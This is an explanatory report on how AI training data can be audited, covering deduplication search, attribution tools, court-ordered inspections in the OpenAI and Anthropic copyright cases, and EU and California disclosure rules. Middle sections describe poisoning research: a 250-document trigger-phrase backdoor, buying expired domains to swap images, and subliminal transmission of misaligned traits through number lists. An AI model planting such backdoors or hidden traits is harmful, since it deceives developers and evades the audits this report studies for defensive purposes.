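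A count of zero means the exact sequence of tokens is absent from the indexed files. The same sentence could still appear in them with a different kind of quotation mark, a line break in the middle or one word changed.

### Finding near-copies

MinHash is a common way to find altered copies. It cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words, such as "add the two numerators" and "the two numerators together". The similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across the two. Comparing every pair in a billion documents in full would be impractical, so MinHash works with a small summary of each document.

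MinHash summarizes a document by applying a hash function to every run of text in it and keeping only the lowest result. The chance that two documents have the same lowest result equals their similarity, meaning the fraction of all the distinct runs in the two documents that appear in both. Repeating this with, say, 100 hash functions gives each document a summary of 100 numbers, and two documents with 80% similarity will match on about 80 of them.

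The program then divides each document's summary into 20 groups of five and compares two documents only if at least one whole group is identical. For a pair with similarity *s*, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰. It is more than 99.9% for documents that share 80% of their runs, 47% for those that share half, and under 1% for those that share a fifth. An auditor can use smaller groups to catch weaker matches, but the program will then have many more pairs to compare.

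Like exact search, MinHash misses translations and thorough paraphrases. Searching by meaning, as Thiel did with images, can find some of these, but there is no sharp line between a copy and another document on the same subject.

### OLMoTrace and the question of cause

Search can also start from a model's answer. Ai2 released OLMoTrace in 2025, and Jiacheng Liu and colleagues describe it in a paper of the same name. The tool finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the ones made of the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the whole answer. This takes a few seconds.

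If Olmo explains how to add fractions and OLMoTrace highlights a sentence in the answer, a user can open a training document that contains the same sentence. The match shows that the sentence was in the training data, but not that the document caused the answer, and the OLMoTrace paper warns against reading its results that way. The model may have learned the method from thousands of other pages that explain it in different words. It could also have put the sentence together itself, as people do with common phrases.

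The direct way to test a document's effect on a model's answers is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the answers. Retraining for every document is far too expensive, so researchers use influence functions, which use the model's internal calculations to estimate how an answer would change if a document had counted slightly more or less in training.

Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* describes a study by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty. They sampled about 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents that Ai2 counts in Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining data, drawing from 576 categories of topic and format. They estimated the documents' influence on four tests. Literature, customer support and other writing about people had an unusually strong influence on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning. Technical and scientific writing mattered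 more for the other three tests.

The pair then tested the estimates by using an "unlearning" method to make Olmo 3 forget the most influential documents in the literature category. Its SocialIQA score fell further than when they made it forget random documents from the same category. This is better evidence of causation than a text match. But unlearning only approximates training without the documents, and the result concerns a large group of them, so an author couldn't use it to determine whether one novel changed one answer.

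### Comparing pages with a web archive

An auditor may also want to know whether the documents are what the developer says they are. If the corpus records web addresses and dates, the auditor can draw a random sample of pages and look up each one in an independent archive, such as the Wayback Machine. The auditor can then extract the archived text and measure how much of it matches the developer's version.

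Ai2 took most of Olmo 3's pages from Common Crawl, so a match between a page in the corpus and Common Crawl's copy would show that Ai2 had processed its source faithfully. A copy made by a different crawler would be better evidence of what the website had displayed.

Many mismatches have innocent causes. A news site may have updated its article between the two visits. The archive may hold only the first paragraph of a page behind a paywall, while the developer had a licence for the rest. Some sites block archives. Extraction programs also sometimes drop a table or include a reader's comment as part of the article, and two programs can extract different text from the same page.

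The auditor would have to inspect the mismatches by hand. Suppose 150 out of 1,000 sampled pages differ and 120 of those have innocent explanations. The remaining 30 pages, or 3% of the sample, could be altered documents or unexplained errors. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so the auditor can say that between 2% and 4% of the corpus has unexplained differences. Pages with no archived copy need their own category, because leaving them out would make the result look better than it is.

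Changed content is a larger problem for datasets of links. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that attackers could buy expired web domains and replace the images at old addresses. It estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B. Hashes of the original images guard against such swaps, because a replacement will not match the original's hash. The lists from LAION's partners worked on LAION-5B partly because LAION had computed such hashes in early 2023.

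None of these comparisons proves that the developer trained on the corpus it handed over, which takes evidence from the training run itself.

### What a random sample can rule out

A random sample of documents can easily miss a rare problem, just as the FDA can when it chooses which trial sites to inspect. A short formula gives how rare a problem must be for a sample to be likely to miss it.

Suppose a fraction *p* of the documents in a corpus is bad. The chance that one random document is fine is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random documents are all fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If an auditor finds nothing, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

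(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a sample of 1,000 documents contains no bad ones, the share of bad documents in the corpus is probably below 0.3%.

An upper limit of 0.3% may be good enough for a claim about spam or the wrong language, but in a corpus of a billion documents it allows for 3 million bad ones. Even if a sample of one million contained no bad documents, the corpus could still contain up to 3,000. A random sample of a million entries from LAION-5B would have had only a 16% chance of including any of the 1,008 confirmed images.

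The formula also assumes that the auditor, not the developer, draws the sample and recognises every bad document in it. If reviewers notice only half of the bad documents, they must sample twice as many documents to reach the same bound. The result also depends on whether they sample the files or the data as used in training, because a document that the developer repeats makes up a larger share of the training than of the files.

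### The 250-document experiment

A few hundred documents can be enough to change how a model behaves. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack.

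The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scaled the amount of clean text to each model's size, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much as the smallest. To this text they added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in a prompt. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, and trained each configuration three times with different random settings, for a total of 72 models. They measured the attack's success by comparing how random the models' output was with and without the phrase.

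The attack was unreliable with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The team saw the same pattern in smaller experiments on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower dataset.

If 250 such documents are hidden among a billion, an auditor's random sample of one million will contain 0.25 of them on average. The chance that it contains at least one is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%.

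| Documents sampled from 1 billion | Chance of drawing at least one of 250 | Bad documents a clean sample cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 22% | 3,000 |
| 5 million | 71% | 600 |
| 12 million | 95% | 250 |

Twelve million documents is about 1.2% of the corpus, which is too many for people to read but not for software. The sample that Matlin and Chakraborty used would have had about a 68% chance of including at least one of 250 bad documents if they had drawn it completely at random. Even if the sample included one, a reviewer might mistake it for a badly extracted web page, since the web contains a lot of gibberish.

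An auditor who knew the phrase could find all 250 documents by searching the whole corpus. Without it, the auditor could search for suspicious repetition, but that would also turn up the huge number of innocent phrases that occur a few hundred times.

The experiment's largest model had 13 billion parameters and saw about 260 billion tokens. Frontier models are much bigger. A corpus of a billion 1,000-token documents would also be about four times as large as the one that model saw, so the table assumes that the result holds for larger corpora. Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and the researchers did not establish that 250 documents in pretraining could implant something more complex, such as subtly insecure code, or that it would survive post-training. Still, the number of documents needed did not rise with model size in the range they tested, so an auditor cannot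 assume that a tiny share of bad data has no effect.

### Preference data that hides its lesson

An auditor who finds the right documents cannot always tell what a model will learn from them. Ai2 describes how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, examined the preference data Ai2 used to train Olmo 3. Training on this data had made the model better overall but more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused.

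A person who read those pairs could have noticed the problem, but there are hundreds of thousands of them, and what matters is their combined effect. Goodfire's method, which predicts changes in behaviour before a full training run, also found an increase in the model's willingness to write fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills fish in a pond, a change nobody would have thought to search for.

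### Traits hidden in ordinary numbers

In some cases, even a perfect reader of the training data would find nothing. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls, and then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model without the owl instruction, on those answers.

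The student picked up the preference. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference did not show this change.

The team repeated the experiment with a teacher that behaved badly because it had been trained on insecure code, and also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers, such as recommending violence, to about 10% of the neutral questions it was asked. The original model never did so, and the control students did so less than 1% of the time. Traits also passed through code and step-by-step solutions to math problems.

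The researchers tried to detect the traits by asking language models to classify the data, and by showing a model many examples in one prompt. Neither method worked reliably. The traits generally did not pass between models from different families, which suggests that they depend on patterns specific to the model that wrote the data.

A short calculation helps explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and a small change, *d*, gives the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how sensitive each output is to each parameter. A small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by a positive multiple of *JᵀJd*. The dot product of that step and *d* is the same multiple of |*Jd*|², which can't be negative. So the student's parameters move towards the teacher's,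 or at worst at right angles to that direction, whatever the prompts are about. The argument fails if the two models start from different parameters.

The calculation covers only one small training step, but it fits the experiments and suggests that an auditor should ask for a record of which model wrote each item, which is more useful here than the text itself. On this evidence, Olmo 3's synthetic data is less worrying where Qwen3 or GPT-4.1 wrote it, because those models are from different families than Olmo 3. A company that trains a new model on text from an earlier version built on the same base model is closer to the conditions of the experiment. Its auditor would need to know how the earlier version behaved and whether anyone had tested it for traits that a filter cannot detect.

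## Training data inspected under court order: the New York Times and Anthropic book cases

Searches like these require access to the corpus, which frontier companies rarely give voluntarily, but American courts can force them to. During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the two sides gather evidence, each must give the other whatever is relevant to the dispute. Lawyers can also question the other side's employees under oath in depositions, and a company that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant records.

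The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of articles. Other publishers and several groups of authors brought similar cases, and in April 2025 a judicial panel combined twelve of them in New York, according to JD Supra's *Privilege Preserved*. District Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence.

### The inspection rooms

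In September 2024 OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company had no efficient way to search its training datasets. They proposed that the plaintiffs search them in a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco with laptops provided by OpenAI, and the court agreed. The News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in the case, later complained about the arrangement in a motion for sanctions. Their lawyers and experts had to fly across the country. By their account, OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches they had started.

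Microsoft agreed to similar inspections of the data it had used to post-train OpenAI's models. The *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) contains the rules.

| Subject | Rule for inspecting Microsoft's data |
|---|---|
| People | The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts, named five business days ahead, with photo identification |
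| Equipment | A secured laptop in a secure room, with no phones or storage devices |
| Software | Microsoft's search tools, plus others that the plaintiffs request and Microsoft approves |
| Hours | Business hours, though searches can run day and night with prior notice |
| Notes | File names and match counts, but no training text |
| Copies | Limited excerpts for court papers, which Microsoft must supply or refuse within seven business days |
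| Secrecy | "Attorneys' eyes only", which generally keeps material from the clients themselves |

These rules let experts search the data, but the company still decides which files go on the laptop. Microsoft provided only post-training data, saying it had not been involved in other stages of training. The plaintiffs reserved the right to dispute that. An inspector cannot tell from the laptop alone whether a dataset is missing, so checking completeness requires other evidence, such as emails, invoices and testimony.

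### Search results erased in 2024

OpenAI gave the publishers two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on OpenAI's hardware. The publishers' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching the training data between November 1 and when they wrote to the court later that month. On November 14, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines.

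OpenAI recovered most of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024). This made the results much less useful, because a match is weak evidence if nobody can tell which dataset it came from. The publishers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the work on purpose, and MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* quotes their letter at length. The training data itself was unaffected, so the publishers could repeat their searches. They then spent another three months negotiating over searches for OpenAI to run.

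Storing the results on a machine that OpenAI's engineers could not change would have been a simple precaution. The publishers had little chance to do this because the whole inspection took place on OpenAI's equipment.

### How many articles the searches found

In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it trained its models on a filtered version of Common Crawl and on datasets it built from other websites, and that both contained news articles. The parties disagree about how many of the publishers' articles were included and whether using them was legal.

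The publishers have listed more than 10.8 million works, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. By OpenAI's count, the publishers' experts say that 6.3 million of these, or 58%, went into training. OpenAI argues that there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million.

Such counts depend on what qualifies as a copy. The Times and the Daily News group asked the judge to rule only on articles that pass two tests. At least 80% of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' version, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. A 500-word article has 498 overlapping three-word sequences, so at least 399 must match. The 16-word test helps exclude articles that merely share many common phrases. The experts also removed quotations before comparing, since two newspapers may quote the same speech. The publishers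 want a jury to consider the articles that match less closely.

No such search was needed for the New York Times Annotated Corpus, which contains more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007. OpenAI had obtained it from the Linguistic Data Consortium, a distributor of language data, under a licence that limited its use to non-commercial education, research and technology development. A text match could have shown that OpenAI had the articles, but not where it got them or what terms it had accepted.

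Tests on the models would have suggested far less copying. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 in which the model repeated one of the publishers' works word for word. Experts for three of the publisher groups used more than 250 million prompts to try to extract articles, and by OpenAI's account they got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of those groups' works. A model can learn from an article without being able to recite it, so a low rate of repetition is poor evidence that the developer did not use it. Statistical tests can detect subtler traces, but their results are sometimes wrong.

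### Testimony about OpenAI's own searches

The sandbox existed because OpenAI had said it could not easily search its data. In their July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs alleged that this statement was false. They relied largely on the testimony of Vincent Monaco, whom OpenAI had chosen to speak for the company. Judge Wang had ordered a second deposition after finding him poorly prepared for the first.

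According to the publishers, Monaco's testimony in April 2026 revealed that OpenAI had already built tools to search its training datasets for their content. The tools were part of Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study and block the repetition of copyrighted text. By June 2023, the company had also collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations and removed personal details from them, but it later argued that preparing a smaller sample for the plaintiffs would be slow and expensive.

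OpenAI had told the court that the Giraffe analysis addressed a different question from the plaintiffs', but admitted that the two were closely related. It also said the 78 million conversations had been available on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers replied that nobody had told them what the files were. Even an inspector with full access can overlook important data if the developer does not provide an index.

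Federal rules let a judge punish a party that disobeys discovery orders by barring some of its evidence or treating disputed facts as proven. If a party destroyed electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can also tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to that party. The publishers asked for both kinds of sanction, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversations even after *Order* (Wang, 2025) required it to preserve them. OpenAI had not commented when *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reported the motion, and the court had not decided it by early September. Much of the testimony is blacked out in the public version, so outsiders cannot judge how far it supports the allegations.

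Still, a voluntary audit would probably have ended with OpenAI's first answer about its search tools. Discovery let the publishers demand a better-prepared witness and compare the testimony with earlier sworn statements. It also covered unusually private records. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

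### The deleted book datasets

The authors' cases against OpenAI concern data that the company had deleted before anyone sued. According to *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), an OpenAI employee downloaded books in 2018 from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that offers free pirated copies. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, and used these to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022.

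The Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) alleges that OpenAI staff had called the datasets "Libgen1" and "Libgen2", and that OpenAI chose blander names for its published paper on GPT-3 to hide where the books came from. It also says that OpenAI has never deleted any other training corpus. The GPT-3 paper disclosed that the model had learned from books, but the dataset names did not indicate that the books were pirated.

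In March 2024 OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". A company lawyer then testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision. When the authors asked for all the reasons, OpenAI refused, citing attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. It also tried to withdraw its earlier statements about non-use.

Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had given up the privilege and had to disclose its internal messages about the deletion. Stein reversed her ruling in February 2026. He reasoned that saying a dataset was no longer in use does not reveal what a lawyer advised, and that OpenAI was not using a belief that its actions were legal as a defense. Depositions established who was involved in the decision to delete and when they made it, but the messages explaining why remain secret.

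Those reasons may greatly affect how much a company owes in damages. A jury can award up to $150,000 per work if it finds that the company knowingly broke copyright law, while a company that proves it acted in good faith may owe as little as $200 per work. OpenAI gave up the good-faith defence, which helped it keep the messages private.

OpenAI eventually recovered versions of Books1 and Books2 and gave them to the authors, who believe the recovered files are incomplete. A hash commitment made when GPT-3 was trained could have settled whether they are. Without one, the authors have to compare the files with whatever totals, logs and descriptions survive.

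### Where Anthropic's books came from

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The case depended on the company's records and its employees' testimony, which Judge William Alsup summarised in a June 2025 ruling. Nobody needed to extract text from Claude, because the plaintiffs did not claim that it had given users illegal copies of their books.

Alsup found that an Anthropic co-founder had downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021, and at least five million copies of books from LibGen that June. In July 2022 the company took at least two million more from another pirate site, the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic later spent millions of dollars on printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

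Download records can show which file Anthropic took, from where and when, and purchase records can show which books it later paid for. Tests on Claude could not have established this history. A pirated novel and a scan of a purchased copy contain essentially the same words, so a model would learn the same things from either. Anthropic also kept pirated books that it had decided not to use for training, and no test of the model could detect those.

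The difference mattered because Alsup judged acquisition and training separately. For each, he considered fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market. He ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use and called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". Scanning purchased books was also fair use. Building a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, even if the company used some of them for training. Buying a book later did not undo the earlier infringement, although it could affect the damages.

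A claim that training data was "lawfully acquired" therefore needs evidence about each copy, not just a list of titles. Other courts may interpret the law differently. The authors suing OpenAI have asked Judge Stein to treat the company's LibGen downloads as separate from training, and they expect OpenAI to argue that the training justified the downloads.

### The list behind the $1.5 billion settlement

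Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion rather than go to trial over the pirated library. To divide the money, the lawyers had to turn millions of downloaded files into a list of books with identifiable owners.

They started with the LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror files and with catalogues of titles, authors and book numbers. They removed duplicates and compared the rest with US Copyright Office records. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its owner had to have registered the copyright within five years of publication. The registration also had to come either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication.

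The final list had 482,460 works, which came to about $3,100 per work before legal fees. Alsup withheld preliminary approval until the lawyers produced a definite list. Authors and publishers could then look up their books online and file claims, so the people who knew most about ownership could correct mistakes. The two sides also had opposing interests in the list's length, because Anthropic had agreed to pay more if it exceeded 500,000 works. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026).

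The list is good evidence that Anthropic downloaded these books, but it does not show which of them were used to train Claude. It also leaves out most of the seven million files, many because they were duplicates and others because the books' owners never registered the copyright in the United States or registered it too late. A book's absence from the list therefore does not show that Anthropic never had it.

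### Narrow questions and secret answers

In a lawsuit, experts look only for evidence that helps decide the case. The Times's experts could search for Times articles but had no reason to look for leaked test questions, dangerous material or wrong labels. The authors' motion against OpenAI covers 194 books. The newest model in their case is GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, so the inspections reveal little about the training data of OpenAI's current models.

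A court also has to decide on the evidence the parties bring. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled two days after Alsup that Meta's training on books was fair use. The authors had presented little evidence that Meta's models hurt their sales, although Chhabria thought such harm would be common. His ruling left open a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them. People who use BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, often upload pieces of a file as they receive it. An auditor could check for such uploads in network records but not in the training data.

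Even this limited inspection took years. The Times first asked for records of OpenAI's training data in February 2024, and Monaco's second deposition took place more than two years later, six weeks after the period for collecting evidence ended. The publishers counted at least 14 motions and 11 hearings in their dispute over OpenAI's search capabilities and chat records. Few individual authors could pay for that much litigation.

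The public sees only part of the results. The authors' filing redacts even the number of books OpenAI downloaded from LibGen. Stein and the lawyers can read the full version, but a researcher studying what GPT-3 learned from has to rely on the unredacted parts. A settlement can also end a case before a jury hears the evidence, as it did for Anthropic.

OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked Stein in September 2026 for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on issues where the important facts are undisputed. The US government filed a brief supporting OpenAI's fair use argument. Stein had not ruled by November 2, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (Axios, 2026) reported that a trial could take place in 2027 if he sends any part of the case to a jury.

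## Training data summaries required by law: the EU template and California's AB 2013

Laws in the European Union and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Anyone can read these summaries, whereas a lawsuit usually gives only the two sides access to training data.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, using the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) covers generative AI systems and lets each developer choose the format of its summary.

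### The Commission's template, field by field

The summary must cover every stage of training. It can leave out documents that a model only looks up while answering a question.

In the first section, the developer identifies itself and the model, names any existing model it modified, and ticks a size range for each type of data. The ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. For images the boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion, and for audio and video they are 10,000 and 1 million hours. These ranges are so broad that Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens and a corpus a thousandth of that size would fall in the same one. The think tank Open Future had proposed exact figures, and criticised the ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. The developer also describes the languages in the data and gives the date it last collected data.

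The second section of the EU template covers data sources. The developer must name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the total size of the public datasets used for one type of data, such as text. At most 33 datasets per type can exceed that threshold. The developer describes smaller ones in general terms.

The rules for private data are looser. If the developer has licensed data from rights holders, it only has to say so and tick the types of data involved. It must name other private datasets only if they are publicly known.

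The EU template requires a developer that crawled the web itself to name its crawlers, give the collection period and describe how the crawlers treat paywalls and robots.txt. The developer must also list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this list. The owner of an unlisted site can ask whether the developer used its content, but the developer doesn't have to answer.

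The domain list also has a large gap because Common Crawl counts as a public dataset. A developer that got a newspaper's pages from Common Crawl does not have to list the newspaper.

The developer then states whether it trained on data from its users and which products that data came from. It names any general-purpose models on the market that it used to generate synthetic data, and describes any other models it used for this. The last field covers all other data, such as scanned books and examples labelled by people.

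EU copyright law lets rights holders opt their works out of automated text and data mining. In the third section, the developer explains how it respected these opt-outs and how it removed illegal material. The template has no field for contamination or label error, so a developer can complete it without mentioning either.

The EU has required a summary for each new model at release since August 2, 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to publish one, and may leave gaps if they justify each one. Open-source models are not exempt. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become its legal provider reports only the data it added.

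### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

Frontier companies were slow to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only a short passage about their data. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from these companies, or from Anthropic, Meta or xAI. The first versions of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and its summary for GPT-5.2 are dated July 29 and July 30, 2026, just before the Commission could start enforcing the rule.

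OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with the model in September. An outsider can test only a few of the summary's statements.

| OpenAI's statement | Could an outsider find it false? |
|---|---|
| The text data exceeds 10 trillion tokens | No, because this requires the corpus or training logs |
| The model is not a modification of an earlier one | No, because OpenAI keeps the weights private |
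| OpenAI's crawler is designed to respect robots.txt | Partly. Site owners can look in their logs for visits from the crawler's published internet addresses, but a violation could be a malfunction |
| OpenAI collected some data no later than August 6, 2026 | Hardly. The model might know about later events, but the wording covers only "some data" |
| The model learned from people's use of ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | Only in rare cases, such as a model repeating distinctive text from someone who had opted out |
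| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated synthetic data | No. A similar writing style would be weak evidence either way |
| OpenAI screens the data for illegal content | No. It says only that its measures "may include" filters and hash matching |

Some problems are visible in the document itself. In the field for the most-crawled domains, OpenAI lists categories, such as academic repositories, government resources and document-sharing services, instead of naming domains. A publisher therefore cannot tell whether its site is among the most crawled.

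OpenAI lists only text from Common Crawl under large public datasets, but it also ticks images, video and audio as types of public data it used. Both can be correct only if it used at least 34 public image datasets, none of them more than 3% of the public image data, and the same goes for video and audio. OpenAI may have used that many, but the list is more likely to be incomplete.

OpenAI also altered the form. The question about licensing deals with rights holders has two boxes, "yes" and "no". OpenAI added a third, "other", and ticked it, explaining that its partnerships "may include" access to content that is not public.

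### How other summaries compare

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated July 23. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, gave the summary's general information section 71% for transparency but only 48% for clarity.

Blankvoort and colleagues divided the EU template into 242 items and scored each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. The best of the five summaries they found was for Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, which scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. In answer to a question about its training data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information. The AI Accountability Lab uses a method based on theirs for *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list of grades in which DeepSeek-V4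 has a D+ for both transparency and usefulness.

These scores reflect how well a developer completed the form, and the evaluators did not inspect any training data. Bria AI's summary got 87% for transparency, and it would have got the same score if the company's claim to have trained its image model only on licensed data were false. The summary reveals little because the template requires few details about licensed data.

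Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses its own questions instead of the EU form. Orr reports that its December 2025 edition found the make-up of training data was still among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. Typical answers to the index's question on how developers acquire data contain little detail. For Anthropic, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a passage from the company's Claude 4 documentation that lists public web pages, data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and data generated internally, but names no datasets.

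### The twelve categories in AB 2013

Since January 1, 2026, section 3111 of the California Civil Code has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. It applies to systems released since January 1, 2022, whether free or paid. The law also covers companies that substantially modify a model, for instance by fine-tuning it (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It exempts systems used only for security and integrity or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government. Small companies and open-weight models are not exempt.

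OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a single short page for all the company's systems.

| Category in the law | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers; no names |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world |
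| Number of data points, as a range or estimate | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Intellectual property or public domain | Includes public domain data and data that "may be protected by copyright" |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | It gets some data through partnerships |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of customers | Some data may include it |
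| Cleaning and processing, and the reasons for it | A "variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing |
| Date of first use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Used |

Nobody can disprove a statement that data "may" include personal information. The dates are more useful because an outsider can compare them with other evidence. OpenAI says it first used its datasets in 2021, although it trained and published GPT-3 in 2020. The company may be counting only datasets for systems the law covers, but the page does not say so.

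The 2018 starting date also differs from the one in the EU summary, where OpenAI gives the crawling period as "approximately March 2013 – May 2026". OpenAI did not exist in March 2013, so it might be going by the age of the pages or including older copies made by someone else. Neither document explains the difference, but a journalist or regulator could ask about it.

### What regulators can demand

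Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and order changes. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most developers must also keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they cleaned it, and hand it over on request. This documentation is confidential and more detailed than the public summary.

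Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and had contacted developers that had not published a training data summary. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

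As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced that it had compared any summary with the training data behind it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but they concerned safety incidents. Under the Commission's notice, the AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether a particular work was in the training data. A novelist can use the office's complaint tool to report a suspicious summary, but the office will not search the data for the novel. An employee who knows that a summary is false can report it through the office's separate whistleblower tool.

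AB 2013 has no penalties or inspection powers of its own. Popular AI expects California to use its Unfair Competition Law against developers that publish nothing or too little, and reports that the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance. If the state sued, it could seek training data through discovery, as the New York Times did.

### xAI's lawsuit against California

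xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and now operates as SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. It had three objections to AB 2013.

One of xAI's claims against AB 2013 is that it violates the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property, and xAI said its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On appeal, xAI added that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replied that the law requires only general descriptions, and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

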